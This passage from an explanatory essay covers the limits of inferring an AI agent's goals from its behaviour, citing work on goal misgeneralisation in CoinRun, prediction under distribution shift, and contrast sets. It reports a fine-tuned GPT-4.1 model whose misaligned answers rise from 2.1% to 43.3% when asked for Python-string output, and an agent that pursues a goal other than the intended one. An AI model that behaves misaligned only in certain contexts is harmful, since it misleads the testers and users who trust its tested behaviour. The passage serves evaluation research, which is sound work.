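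Naming the goal is harder to justify. C may want cheese soon, dislike walking, or take whatever edible thing is close. Rajcic and Søgaard's problem of how finely to describe a goal applies even to an agent that has only one. A test compares only the candidates that the tester thought of, so the one that fits best may still be a poor description. If B alternates between two goals, naming only one will be wrong half the time.

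We also cannot infer from the map how a model will behave in contexts unlike those tested. One of the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained, a version of GPT-4.1, gave misaligned answers to at most 2.1% of ordinary questions but to 43.3% when asked to write its answer as a Python string.

Knowing the goal would not always solve this problem. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes an AI that wants patients to recover and correctly predicts the effects of two treatments, P and Q, in the patients it has seen. Doctors then want to use it for patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a fixed level. One account of how the body works implies that P would help 80% of these patients and Q 20%, while another implies 40% for P and 80% for Q. Both accounts fit all the earlier records exactly, so an observer who doesn't know which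 one the AI has learned can't tell which treatment it will choose.

The records sometimes let an observer rule out an action, especially if the new condition was already common in them. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something has changed, and not how, its past behaviour rules out nothing. The same is true if the AI pursues a proxy whose relation to the measured outcome is completely unknown. Assuming the two are closely related restores some limits on what the AI might prefer, but in their medical example those limits are too wide to exclude either treatment.

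### A defence of simple two-way tests

A developer who wants an agent to collect coins may only need to know whether it does, and moving the coin is a good test of that. If the agent would miss the coin in 40% of levels, a test of ten levels has a 99.4% chance of including at least one miss. A single miss could be an accident, and the tester should check that the agent can reach the coin when nothing competes with it, but the tester doesn't need to decide what the agent wants instead, or whether it wants anything.

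A pass is much less informative than a failure. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) makes this point about sets of test items that differ in small but important ways. Such sets can show that a model draws a distinction in the wrong place, but they can't confirm that it draws it in the right place, because nobody can test every nearby case. Ordinary test sets have the same limitation. If an agent passes 200 independent tests, its failure rate in situations of that kind is probably below 1.5%. But an agent that fails in one context in a thousand will pass all 200 tests in randomly chosen contexts 82% of the time.

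A test that takes little effort to run can still lead to a remedy if it finds a failure. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun by moving the coin in a small share of training levels. They didn't need to know whether the original agent's goal was to reach the right-hand end of the level or to reach the wall, or whether it had only learned to keep moving right.
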